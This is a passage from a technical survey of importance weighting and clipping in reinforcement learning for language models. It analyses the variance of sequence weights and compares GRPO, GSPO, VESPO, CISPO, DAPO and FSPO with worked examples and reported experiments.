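The last expression is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions, written $d$ below. For the fair and the bent coin, the weights are 1.2 and 0.8. Their squares average to 1.04, so $d$ is 0.04.

Let $W$ be the full sequence weight of a response with $T$ tokens. If the token weights at different positions are independent and all have the same $d$, the average of the squared product is the product of the averages:

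$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[W^2]=(1+d)^T,\qquad \mathrm{Var}_\mu(W)=(1+d)^T-1.$$

Zhang and colleagues derive this formula under independence, with a separate divergence for each position. The result also holds without independence if $d$ is the same after every prefix, because each new token then multiplies the average square by exactly $1+d$.

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted responses that would be as informative as the weighted ones. The usual estimate for $N$ responses is $(\sum_i W_i)^2/\sum_i W_i^2$. For a large batch it comes to about $N/(1+d)^T$, which gives these shares of the batch:

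| Response length | d = 0.0001 | d = 0.001 | d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 tokens | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 8,000 tokens | 45% | 0.03% | practically zero |

DeepSeek-R1 used rounds of 8,192 responses. With $d=0.001$, a round of that size is worth about 3,000 responses if each has 1,000 tokens, and about three if each has 8,000. This divergence is not unusually large. In the stable run by Hu and colleagues, the KL divergence was at least 0.0007 per token. The chi-squared divergence of two close distributions is about twice their KL divergence, so $d$ in that run was at least roughly 0.0014.

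The logarithm of a response's weight is the sum of the logarithms of its token weights, so noise accumulates with length. When the policies are close, the logarithm of a token weight has a mean of about $-d/2$ and a variance of about $d$. Over 8,000 tokens with $d=0.001$, the sum has a mean of about −4 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. If the sum is normally distributed, the median weight is only 0.018, and the 0.2% of responses with weights above 55 account for half of the total weight. A batch with none of these responses produces an update that is far too small, while one or two of them are enough to dominate a batch's update.

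Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) proved a limiting version of this in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*. As the number of steps grows, the full weight tends to zero with probability 1, although its average stays at 1. They also proved that the variance of the weighted reward eventually grows at least exponentially. Both proofs assume a process that keeps returning to the same states. A text never returns to an earlier prefix, so the theorems apply to language models only by analogy. However, the formula above gives the same conclusion without that assumption.

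There is some evidence for the independence assumption. Zhang and colleagues measured the logarithm of the prefix weight at three points in the training of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Its standard deviation at position $t$ grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt t$, as it would for a sum of uncorrelated terms. This measurement describes the typical spread of the weights but is less informative about the rare, very large weights that make up most of the variance.

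### What a better estimator could save

The prefix weight leaves out the tokens after position $t$, so its variance is $(1+d)^t-1$. With $d=0.001$, the prefix weight of the 100th token in a 1,000-token response has a variance of about 0.11, compared with 1.72 for the full weight. This difference shrinks for later tokens and is zero at the last one. Zhang and colleagues also prove, without assuming independence, that the full weight has the larger variance whenever the policies differ on later tokens.

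However, a lower variance for each weight does not guarantee a lower variance for the estimate, because the estimate is a sum of weighted terms and its variance also depends on how those terms vary together. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 after the first coin toss and −1 after the second, so the total is always 0. The full weight multiplies this total, so its estimate is always 0. Per-decision weighting gives $w_1-w_1w_2$, which is −0.24 after two heads and +0.24 after heads then tails. This estimate is right on average, but its variance is 0.04, compared with 0 for the full-weight estimate.

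Liu and colleagues constructed three two-step problems that show the same effect with more ordinary rewards. Per-decision weighting raised the variance from 0.12 to 0.24 in one problem and lowered it from 0.54 to 0.45 in another. They proved that per-decision weighting cannot have higher variance than the full weight if responses with large weights also tend to have large weighted rewards, which they expect when the target policy is close to optimal. With a single reward at the end, the two methods give the same estimate of the expected reward, but per-decision weighting could still raise or lower the variance of the gradient, which is a sum over tokens. Zhang and colleagues' proof compares the variances of the weights, so it does not establish that the prefix-weighted gradient is less noisy.

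Another method weights each state by how much more often the target policy visits it than the policy that generated the data. When many histories lead to the same state, the variance can grow in proportion to $T^2$ instead of exponentially. Liu and colleagues prove that this weight is the average of the prefix weights over all those histories. In text, the state is the prefix, which has only one history, so there is nothing to average and the method doesn't reduce the variance.

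This might suggest that the noise is unavoidable, and a well-known theorem appears to confirm it. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, studied decision problems shaped like a tree, in which the state is the complete history and the only reward comes at the end. Text generation has this shape. They proved that if an estimator of the target policy's expected reward is unbiased and assumes nothing about the environment, its variance for one trajectory is at least

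$$\sum_{t=1}^{T+1}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\Big(\prod_{k<t}w_k\Big)^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(V^\pi(s_t)\,\big|\,s_{t-1},y_{t-1}\big)\Big].$$

The squared prefix weight in this bound grows exponentially, but it multiplies a variance that is usually zero in text. That variance measures how unpredictably the environment responds to an action, and in text the chosen token fully determines the next prefix. The model's random choice of tokens does not enter the bound. The bound can still include a term for the random choice of prompt, which has weight 1, and a term for randomness in the grading. It is zero when the prompt is fixed and the grading program always gives the same answer the same mark.

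The bound becomes severe when the environment is random. If a grader randomly gives the wrong mark 5% of the time, the reward has a variance of about 0.05 even when the text is known. With $d=0.001$ and 8,000 tokens, the bound multiplies this variance by nearly 3,000. The standard error of the estimated success rate is then at least 0.13, even with 8,192 responses to one prompt. Tools with unpredictable outputs have a similar effect once the model calls them.

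Jiang and Li's own estimator reaches the bound if it has perfect information. It starts with a prediction $\hat V$ of the current policy's expected reward, and adds a weighted correction wherever the observed response departs from the prediction:

$$\hat V(x)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\prod_{k\le t}w_k\Big)\Big(r_t+\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat Q(s_t,y_t)\Big).$$

Here $\hat Q$ predicts the reward after a given token, $\hat V$ is the average of $\hat Q$ over the current policy's choices, and $\hat V(s_{T+1})$ is zero. The estimator is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, because the corrections cancel the prediction errors on average. If the predictions are perfect and the environment is deterministic, every bracket is zero, so the size of the weights does not affect the estimate.

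*From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient* (Huang and Jiang, 2019) extended the estimator and the bound to gradients, for data from the current policy. Zero variance then requires accurate estimates of the values and of their gradients with respect to the policy's parameters. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, the extended estimator had over 60% less variance than the standard policy gradient. Its advantage over more refined methods shrank as the policy approached the optimum, where the values were harder to predict.

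To get these predictions, Huang and Jiang simulated many continuations from each state in a learned model of the environment. They note that this makes little sense if the original problem is itself a simulation. For a language model, it would mean generating new text with the current policy from every prefix, which is the computation that reusing old responses is meant to avoid. A trained value network could replace the simulations, but Zheng and colleagues had a discouraging experience with such networks. In theory, then, the noise could be much lower, but the theory provides no way to achieve this with little computation, and most algorithms for language models allow some bias instead.

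### GSPO's objective and gradient

GSPO, which Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team published in July 2025, accepts this trade by using the geometric mean of the token weights, $s_i$. Its objective applies PPO's clipping to one such weight per response:

$$\mathcal J_{\text{GSPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\Big].$$

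Leaving clipping aside, and with token weights that cover only staleness, the gradients of GSPO and GRPO are

$$\text{GSPO:}\quad\frac1G\sum_{i}A_i\,\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t}s_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,y_{i,<t}),$$

$$\text{GRPO:}\quad\frac1G\sum_{i}A_i\,\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t}w_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,y_{i,<t}).$$

GSPO differs from GRPO only in giving all the tokens of a response the same weight. If a four-token response has token weights of 2, 0.5, 1 and 1, GRPO weights the first token's gradient four times as heavily as the second's, while GSPO gives each token a weight of 1. Zheng and colleagues regard GRPO's unequal weights as a source of instability. They also define a variant, GSPO-token, that keeps the shared weight but allows a different advantage for each token, for example in multi-turn conversations. If all the advantages in a response are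 equal, GSPO-token is numerically identical to GSPO.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization gives two reasons for taking the $T$-th root. The root reduces the variance, since otherwise a change in a few tokens' probabilities could dramatically alter the weight of the whole response. It also puts responses of all lengths on a common scale, so one clipping range works for all of them. With $d=0.001$ and 1,000 tokens, the logarithm of the full weight has a standard deviation of about 1, compared with about 0.001 for the logarithm of $s_i$.

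### One sample per position

Zheng and colleagues' case for weighting whole responses is an argument in four steps:

1. Importance sampling corrects the difference between two distributions by averaging over many samples from the behaviour distribution.
2. GRPO has only one sample, a single token, from the next-token distribution at each position.
3. The token weight therefore cannot correct the distribution. It adds noise instead, which accumulates over long responses and which clipping makes worse.
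4. Since the reward belongs to the whole response, "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward", and the correction should apply to whole responses too.

The third step does not follow from the first two. A single weighted sample is a noisy but unbiased estimate, and averaging over many different distributions works as well as averaging over one. Suppose there are 10,000 coins, each bent differently, and we estimate each coin's payout from one weighted toss of a fair coin. Each toss gives a poor estimate for its own bent coin, but the average of all 10,000 is a good estimate of the bent coins' average payout. Likewise, the token-weighted gradient averages over the many thousands of positions in a batch. REINFORCE on fresh data also has only one token from each next-token distribution, and it still follows the true gradient on average.

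The number of samples per distribution also doesn't determine how noisy the weights are. A group of 16 responses provides 16 samples from one distribution over responses, which satisfies the first step better than GRPO does. But with $d=0.001$ and 8,000 tokens, the full weight of each response has a variance of nearly 3,000, compared with 0.001 for a token weight. Token weights multiply separate terms of the gradient, so their noise adds up along a response without compounding.

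Token weights can still be erratic in practice, especially in mixture-of-experts models. In one 48-layer model, Zheng and colleagues found that about 10% of the sub-networks active for the same response changed after each update. This is evidence of large token-level noise, and it supports their choice of a length-normalised weight better than the claim that one sample cannot correct a distribution.

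The principle in the fourth step has better support, because the full sequence weight corrects all three mismatches and the token weight corrects only one. However, GSPO uses the $T$-th root of the full weight.

This root is not a valid importance weight. Suppose we toss the fair coin 100 times and want to know the bent coin's share of heads, which is 60%. Weighting each series of tosses by the full product gives 60% on average. Weighting by the geometric mean, and dividing by the average weight, gives 50.1%, almost the same as no correction at all. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, give the general formula. For responses of length $T$, the weighted data represent a distribution proportional to

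$$\mu(y\mid x)^{1-1/T}\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/T},$$

which approaches the behaviour policy as $T$ grows. They also point out that the root hides differences in length. If every token weight is 1.001, an 8,000-token response has the same $s_i$ as the 1,000-token response described earlier, but its full weight is nearly 3,000 instead of 2.72.

### The geometric mean as a measure of drift

GSPO's weight is easier to defend as a measure of how far the current policy has moved from the one that generated the response. Given a prefix, the average of $\log w_t$ under the behaviour policy is minus the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. The logarithm of $s_i$ is the average of $\log w_t$ over one response, so $-\log s_i$ estimates the divergence per token. Liu and colleagues proved that, for processes that return to the same states, the geometric mean of the ratios tends to $e^{-c}$,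 where $c$ is the average KL divergence. Zheng and colleagues themselves describe a response's probability ratio as a measure of how far it deviates from the current policy, which clipping can use to exclude responses that deviate too far.

A single response measures drift rather imprecisely. With $d=0.001$, the average of $\log s_i$ is about −0.0005, but for 1,000 tokens its standard deviation is 0.001, twice as large as the drift itself. The two become equal at about 4,000 tokens. Rises and falls in probability also cancel, so $s_i$ is exactly 1 if half of the tokens in a response have doubled in probability and the other half have halved. Zheng and colleagues see this tolerance as an advantage, because small numerical differences between the two engines should largely cancel over a response, and a trainer could then use the generating engine's probabilities directly without recomputing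 them.

On this reading, GSPO hardly reweights the data, because an $s_i$ within a few thousandths of 1 barely changes the size of an update. Without clipping, GSPO would be almost the same as REINFORCE on stale responses with no importance weights and with each response's gradient divided by its length. Its practical difference from GRPO must then come mainly from the absence of token weights and its much narrower clipping range, which determines which responses contribute to the update.

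In December, five months after introducing GSPO, Zheng and colleagues published a justification of the token-level objective, the first-order approximation described earlier. They wrote that the gradient with the full sequence weight is usually intractable because of its variance and numerical range, and that the token weight is an inherent part of the approximation. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a token weight cannot correct a distribution. They also argued that GSPO's division by length breaks the approximation and biases the objective. They did not withdraw GSPO, and they left the comparison between clipping tokens and clipping whole responses to future work.

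### VESPO's reshaped sequence weight

VESPO, from the company Xiaohongshu, keeps the full product $W$ and limits its influence with a smooth function. Shen and colleagues start from the observation that replacing $W$ with any function $\phi(W)$ is equivalent, up to a constant, to averaging over a different distribution $Q$, proportional to $\mu\,\phi(W)$. They therefore choose a suitable $Q$ and work out the function from it. Their $Q$ solves

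$$\min_Q\; D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\mu)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\log W]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_Q[W]\le C.$$

The first term keeps $Q$ close to the behaviour policy, whose responses are the only data available. The second moves $Q$ towards responses that have high probability under the current policy. Without the constraint, $Q$ is the behaviour policy when $\alpha=0$ and the current policy when $\alpha=1$. The constraint limits the noise because, for ordinary importance weights, $\mathbb{E}_Q[W]$ is the average squared weight.

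To solve the problem, Shen and colleagues add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$ and set the derivative with respect to $Q$ to zero. This gives $\log(Q/\mu)=\alpha\log W-\lambda W$ plus a constant, so $Q$ is proportional to $\mu\,W^\alpha e^{-\lambda W}$. They rescale the resulting function so that it equals 1 when the policies agree:

$$\phi(W)=W^{c_1}e^{c_2(1-W)}.$$

In the algorithm, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed settings that Shen and colleagues chose by experiment. They use $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = 3$ for responses with positive advantages, and $c_1 = 3$ and $c_2 = 2$ for those with negative advantages.

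| Full sequence weight W | VESPO's weight, positive advantage | VESPO's weight, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.04 |

VESPO's weight never exceeds about 1.24, however long the response, so no single response can dominate a batch through a huge weight. Shen and colleagues also prove a bound on the average square of the weight. Unlike the maximum, that bound assumes the constraint with $C$, which fixed settings do not enforce.

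VESPO again introduces bias. For a successful response that has become twice as probable, exact importance sampling would double the update, while VESPO divides it by five. Around $W=1$, VESPO's weight for positive advantages falls as $W$ rises, whereas an importance weight would rise. VESPO therefore works more like gradual clipping of whole responses than a correction for stale data. Long responses can also lose most of their influence. In the earlier example with 8,000 tokens, the median full weight of 0.018 becomes about 0.006 for a positive advantage and 0.00004 for a negative one.

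In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, with eight mini-batches per batch, VESPO averaged 70.0% on four mathematics benchmarks, against 59.1% for GSPO and 57.0% for GRPO. The competing methods used their published settings, which had been chosen for other training set-ups. On the smaller Qwen3-8B-Base, VESPO averaged 60.9%, the same as SAPO, which applies a smooth limit to each token weight.

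Shen and colleagues also tested VESPO with length normalisation. Dividing the logarithm of $W$ by $T$ made training collapse after about 350 steps, and dividing it by $\sqrt T$ caused periodic spikes in the gradient. They attribute the collapse to long responses dominating the updates and making the model write still longer ones. A simpler explanation may be that after division by $T$, the weight of a long response is almost always close to 1, and so is $\phi$, so VESPO no longer suppresses anything. GSPO avoids this by using a clipping range narrow enough for the normalised weight. The experiment therefore shows that VESPO's settings need the full product, not that length normalisation must fail.

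## What clipping removes at each level

When nothing is clipped, GRPO and GSPO make similar updates, because most token weights are close to 1 and GSPO's weight is even closer. Clipping can make the updates differ much more, because it reduces the contribution of a token or a whole response to zero. What it removes depends on the sign of the advantage, the direction in which the probability has moved, and whether the rule applies to tokens or responses.

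### PPO's rule in four cases

PPO's objective takes the smaller of two quantities, $wA$ and $\text{clip}(w,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A$. If $wA$ is smaller, the token contributes the usual gradient, $wA\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. If the clipped quantity is smaller, the token contributes nothing, because a small change in the policy does not alter a constant. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and advantages of 1 and −1, there are four cases outside the range:

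| Advantage | Token weight | $wA$ | Clipped quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | no gradient |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | gradient with weight 0.6 |
| −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.8 | no gradient |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | gradient with weight 1.5 |

The rule drops an update that would push a probability further outside the range, but keeps one that would bring it back. For example, a token with a weight of 1.5 has become more probable since the model wrote the response. The rule drops the update that would raise its probability further if the response was good, but keeps the update that would lower it if the response was bad.

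The weight shrinks the correction for a rewarded token that has become less probable, because it is below 1, and enlarges the correction for a penalised token that has become more probable, because it is above 1. PPO sets no upper limit on the weight in the second case. If a token's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.02, its weight is 20, and in a penalised response its gradient counts 20 times as much as that of an unchanged token. Only rare tokens can reach such weights, because a token that had probability 0.5 can have a weight of at most 2. Training programs often add a separate upper limit for negative advantages, called dual clipping. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses one in its experiments.

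*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same four cases apply in GSPO, where each weight belongs to a whole response. A penalised response with a large weight still contributes to the gradient, although length normalisation keeps that weight close to 1.

Some evidence suggests that training needs these corrective updates. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one that reported engine mismatch) tested a two-sided rule that drops every token outside the range, whatever its advantage. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained with this rule on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, accuracy rose quickly at first, but the runs tended to collapse later. Another version balanced speed and stability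 better by restoring the corrective updates for tokens far outside the range, meaning rewarded tokens with weights below 0.4 and penalised tokens with weights above 3. That version used the weights only to decide which tokens to keep, so its success supports the direction of PPO's corrections but not their unlimited size.

Clipping removes only a token's own contribution to the update, so updates from other tokens can still move its probability outside the range through the shared parameters. If the weights measure only staleness, clipping has no effect on the first mini-batch, where they all equal 1.

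### Dropping a token or capping its weight

CISPO, an algorithm that the company MiniMax introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), limits the weight and keeps the token. It multiplies each token's gradient by

$$\min(w_t,\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A,$$

and treats the capped weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. With a cap of 1.2, the four tokens in the table would have weights of 1.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.2. None of them disappears, and the penalised token with the large weight gets a limit that PPO does not give it.

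MiniMax developed CISPO after GRPO failed to produce long chains of reasoning in its new model. The company traced the problem to clipping through controlled comparisons. Words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. The base model gave them low probabilities, and their weights tended to become large during training. After the first update, clipping removed these tokens from later updates on the same batch. MiniMax made 16 per batch, so a token whose weight left the clipping range early could miss most of them.

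A limit on the ratio is much stricter for rare tokens than for common ones. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a rewarded token that had probability 0.01 stops contributing to the gradient once its probability reaches 0.012. A token that had probability 0.9 can't exceed the limit, because its weight would be only 1.11 even if its probability rose to 1. Once a rare token's weight passes the limit, good responses no longer raise its probability, but bad ones still lower it, with a gradient multiplied by the large weight. CISPO applies the same cap to the weight in good and bad responses.

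DAPO, another 2025 variant of GRPO, keeps PPO's rule but raises the upper limit, typically from 1.2 to 1.28. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a higher limit can encourage exploration by allowing larger updates for tokens that training is making more probable. The probability of the rare token in the example could then rise to 0.0128 before the token stopped contributing. MiniMax found the higher limit less effective with its 16 updates per batch, which is plausible because the change adds little room for a rare token's probability to rise.

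MiniMax compared the three algorithms by training Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems and testing it on the 2024 AIME. CISPO reached DAPO's accuracy in half as many training steps and outperformed GRPO. These results support the algorithm as a whole, but they cannot confirm that the reflective words were responsible. MiniMax has continued to use CISPO, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes the same upper cap with a lower bound of zero, so a token that has become very improbable has very little influence.

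CISPO never stops raising a rewarded token's probability, and Zheng and colleagues argued in December 2025 that this can make training unstable. They did not run CISPO, but they tested a fairly similar method, their own algorithm without clipping and with token weights capped at 5. Training collapsed when they split each batch into two or four mini-batches. This shows that a cap on the weights can be an inadequate substitute for clipping. It does not rule out a stable CISPO, because a cap of 5 is loose and the runs generated responses in 8-bit precision as a deliberate stress test.

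### The same response under GRPO and GSPO

Zheng and colleagues set GSPO's clipping range from 0.0003 below 1 to 0.0004 above it. For the GRPO baseline in the same experiments, they used 0.2 below and 0.27 above. The table shows the effect of the upper limits, 1.27 for GRPO and 1.0004 for GSPO, on four rewarded responses.

| Token weights | GRPO | GSPO's weight | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens: one at 1.5, the rest at 1 | drops one token | 1.0004055 | drops all 1,000 |
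| 2,000 tokens: one at 1.5, the rest at 1 | drops one token | 1.0002028 | keeps all 2,000 |
| 1,000 tokens: one at 1.5, one at 0.67, the rest at 1 | drops one token | 1.000005 | keeps all 1,000 |
| 1,000 tokens: all at 1.0005 | drops nothing | 1.0005 | drops all 1,000 |

GRPO checks the change in each token's log-probability separately, while GSPO checks the average change across the response. One large change is enough to trigger clipping in GRPO, whereas many tiny changes in the same direction can trigger it in GSPO. Because GSPO averages the changes, a rise in one token's log-probability can cancel a fall in another's.

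GSPO's range is much wider for a whole response than it looks. The upper limit allows a 1,000-token response to become about 1.49 times as probable, a 2,000-token response 2.23 times, and an 8,000-token response about 25 times. If the probabilities of the other tokens stay the same, a single token in a 4,000-token response could become almost five times as probable before GSPO clipped the response.

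The two rules therefore differ in how they treat a rare word such as "Wait" when its weight is 1.5 in a good response. GRPO leaves the word out and reinforces every other token. GSPO reinforces either the whole response, including the word, or none of it. In the 1,000-token example, a weight of 1.49 instead of 1.5 would be enough to keep the whole response. Li and colleagues derive the general condition. A change in a few tokens pushes a response over the upper limit if the sum of the changes in their log-probabilities, divided by the response's length, exceeds the remaining distance to the limit on a log scale.

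GSPO clipped about two orders of magnitude more tokens than GRPO, and Zheng and colleagues found that adjusting the clipping ranges did not remove this gap. GSPO still reached higher training accuracy and better benchmark results with the same amount of computation. They conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy and use the data inefficiently.

The gap is less surprising given that GSPO's count includes every token in a clipped response, while GRPO's includes only the tokens clipped individually. In the first row of the table, the same change in one token adds 1 to GRPO's count and 1,000 to GSPO's, even though the other 999 tokens did not change. A modest number of clipped responses can therefore produce a large number of clipped tokens. The experiment also changed the weight and the unit of clipping together, and the GRPO runs needed Routing Replay, which reuses the old model's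 choice of sub-networks, while the GSPO runs did not. The faster learning is evidence for GSPO as a complete algorithm, but it does not establish that discarding whole responses is better than discarding tokens.

### How the range treats long and short responses

As in the examples with 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, a short response is easier for a single token to push out of GSPO's range than a long one. Mao and colleagues studied how the chance of clipping depends on length. They call a rule length-fair if it accepts about the same share of responses at every length.

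Their analysis treats the logarithm of the full sequence weight as approximately normal for long responses, with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt T$ for $T$ tokens. More than 217,000 responses from their own training fitted this pattern well, apart from slightly heavier tails, with $\sigma\approx0.03$. If the average of the logarithm is close to zero, the probability that it lies outside a symmetric range is

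$$2\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\xi}{\sigma\sqrt T}\right)\quad\text{for a fixed range }\pm\xi\text{ on the full weight,}$$

$$2\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\xi\sqrt T}{\sigma}\right)\quad\text{for a fixed range }\pm\xi\text{ on GSPO's weight,}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two formulas depend on length in opposite ways. As a response grows, the spread of the full weight increases and more responses leave a fixed range. The spread of GSPO's weight shrinks, so fewer do.

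Mao and colleagues propose a third rule, FSPO (Fair Sequence Policy Optimization). It clips the logarithm of the full weight at $\pm c\sqrt T$, so the range widens at the same rate as the spread. The table uses these formulas with $\sigma=0.0304$, an upper limit of 1.667 on the full weight, GSPO's published upper limit of 1.0004, and $c=0.03$ for FSPO.

| Response length | Full weight, fixed range | GSPO | FSPO |
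|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 60% outside | 68% outside | 32% outside |
| 4,000 tokens | 79% outside | 41% outside | 32% outside |
| 16,000 tokens | 89% outside | 10% outside | 32% outside |

The actual clipped shares are roughly half as large, because PPO clips on only one side of the range for each sign of the advantage. Mao and colleagues observed the predicted patterns in training. They measure unfairness as half the average relative deviation of the acceptance rate from its mean. This value was 0.264 for GSPO, 0.162 for the fixed range on the full weight and 0.037 for FSPO. They also prove that a small value keeps the clipped update close in direction to the unclipped one, if clipping does little damage among responses of the same length.

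In experiments on Qwen3-8B-Base, FSPO's final average on three mathematics benchmarks was 49.0%, compared with 47.1% for GRPO, 46.8% for GSPO and 46.1% for clipping the full weight to a fixed range. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, FSPO had the highest final average but not the highest peak. The comparison with the fixed range is the most informative because both methods use the full weight and differ mainly in their ranges. Raising the fixed upper limit to 20 did not help, which suggests that FSPO's advantage was not simply due to greater tolerance of long responses. The comparison with GSPO is less direct because FSPO also multiplies each gradient by the full weight, while GSPO uses its $T$-th root.

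Unequal clipping may change behaviour as well as accuracy. When the fixed range was applied to the full weight, responses eventually became very long and contained a lot of filler. Mao and colleagues suggest that clipping removed the penalties for long wrong answers, so training did less to discourage length.

Their formulas set the average of the logarithm to zero, which could matter for GSPO. They did this because the average was small in their runs, and they note that other settings may need a better treatment. With the divergence $d=0.001$ from the previous section, the logarithm of GSPO's weight averages −0.0005, already below the lower limit of about −0.0003. Under the normal approximation, GSPO would drop 58% of penalised responses with 1,000 tokens and 71% of those with 8,000, compared with 18% and less than 1% of rewarded responses. Clipping would then remove the penalty from long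 wrong answers more often than from short ones, the opposite of the pattern in the table. This calculation assumes that the drift is unrelated to the reward, but training tends to raise the probabilities of rewarded responses and lower those of penalised ones.

### Training without importance weights

In GRPO and GSPO, the importance weight both multiplies the gradient and determines what is clipped. Yao and colleagues separated these two roles. In one version of GRPO, they kept PPO's clipping rule but removed the multiplication, so each token's gradient was either unscaled or zero. They compared this version with the same algorithm with weights, ordinary GRPO, and plain REINFORCE, which had neither weights nor clipping. All the clipped versions used a range of 0.2 on each side.

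On GSM8K, the three clipped algorithms had nearly identical learning curves at several degrees of staleness, while REINFORCE collapsed. Clipping therefore stabilised training even without weights, and the weights added almost nothing. Experiments with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on ToolACE, a set of tasks that require calling software tools, gave similar results.

Most token weights are close to 1, so multiplying a gradient by them hardly changes it. Removing the tokens whose weights are furthest from 1, however, can prevent a runaway change. Without the multiplication, a penalised token with a weight of 20 counts once instead of 20 times.

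Yao and colleagues then widened the range to 0.6 below 1 and 2.0 above it, so rewarded tokens contributed until their weight reached 3. Training without importance weights became faster and stayed stable, except when it used only responses from the initial model. Raising the learning rate for GRPO with the usual range did not produce the same improvement. The usual range seems to discard useful updates in these tasks, as MiniMax also found, but some limit is still necessary.

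Their test of GSPO was preliminary. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems, with a clipping range from 0.0006 below 1 to 0.0008 above it. The learning curves with and without the sequence weight mostly overlapped, as expected for a weight so close to 1. The test supports the view that GSPO's weight is unnecessary as a correction, but it doesn't show how much clipping contributes, because every run used clipping.

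The December experiments by Zheng and colleagues limit this conclusion. They first trained with one update per batch, so there was no staleness and the weight corrected only engine mismatch. Training collapsed quickly when they removed the weight. This is compatible with the result of Yao and colleagues, who varied staleness and set engine mismatch aside. When Zheng and colleagues made several updates per batch, training needed clipping as well as the weight. Clipping stops a token's gradient, which can limit staleness by slowing the policy's movement but does not remove numerical differences between two engines.

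*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) found the same division in one set of experiments. Training with the clipping rules of PPO and DAPO did not collapse when the generator received new parameters only every 64 steps, but it did when the generator used 8-bit numbers and the trainer used higher precision.

### The bias that a group average does not cancel

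Capping the weights has a side effect that subtracting the group's average reward does not remove. If every response earns a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, and exact token weights give an average gradient of zero, but capped weights generally give a nonzero one.

Suppose the next word after a prefix is either "so" or "thus", and the choice has no effect on the reward. The behaviour policy wrote "so" 10% of the time, while the current policy would write it 20% of the time. The table shows the effect on the raw score of "so" when the token weight is capped at 1.2.

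| Word in the response | Share of responses | Gradient on "so" | Exact weight | Capped weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.2 |
| thus | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Average weighted gradient | | | 0 | −0.064 |

With the cap, a positive advantage pushes "so" back towards its old probability for reasons unrelated to the task, and a negative advantage pushes it further away. Marek and Ryabinin call this effect drift. Without weights, the average is −0.10 and the drift is stronger.

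The pushes generally do not cancel, even though the advantages of a group add up to zero, because that sum is over all the responses to a prompt and the pushes affect different prefixes. For example, responses that begin with a correct step mostly succeed, so their average advantage might be 0.5, while responses that begin with a mistake might average −0.5. The first set pushes the model towards the behaviour policy after the correct step, and the second pushes the model away from it after the mistake.

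In October 2026 Han and Hu proved a general version. Let $f(w_t)$ be a limited weight, and let $\bar g(s_t)$ be the average of $f(w_t)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the behaviour policy's choices after prefix $s_t$. This average was −0.064 in the example. With a group average as the baseline, and leaving aside the constant factor described earlier, the expected update is

$$g^{\text{token}}+\text{Cov}_\mu\Big(R,\ \sum_t\bar g(s_t)\Big).$$

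Here $g^{\text{token}}$ is the update that the limited weights would give with the behaviour policy's true advantage for each token. The covariance is the bias, which is zero if the weights are exact or the policies are identical, and generally nonzero otherwise.

With a limited weight on the whole response, no such term remains. The average weighted gradient is then a single fixed quantity for each prompt, and it cancels because the group's centred rewards add up to zero. This advantage of weighting whole responses is narrow, because Han and Hu measure each method against its own target. The gradient computed with a limited sequence weight still differs from the true gradient for the reasons in the previous two sections.

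The proposition covers limits that depend only on the weight, while PPO's rule also depends on the sign of the advantage. The example suggests that PPO's rule can be biased even when the average advantage at a prefix is zero. When the advantage is 1, PPO drops "so" because its weight is 2, and the average gradient for "so" is −0.16. When the advantage is −1, PPO keeps both words and the average gradient is zero. If the two advantages are equally common, the overall average is −0.08, which is why clipping can change a model even under random rewards.

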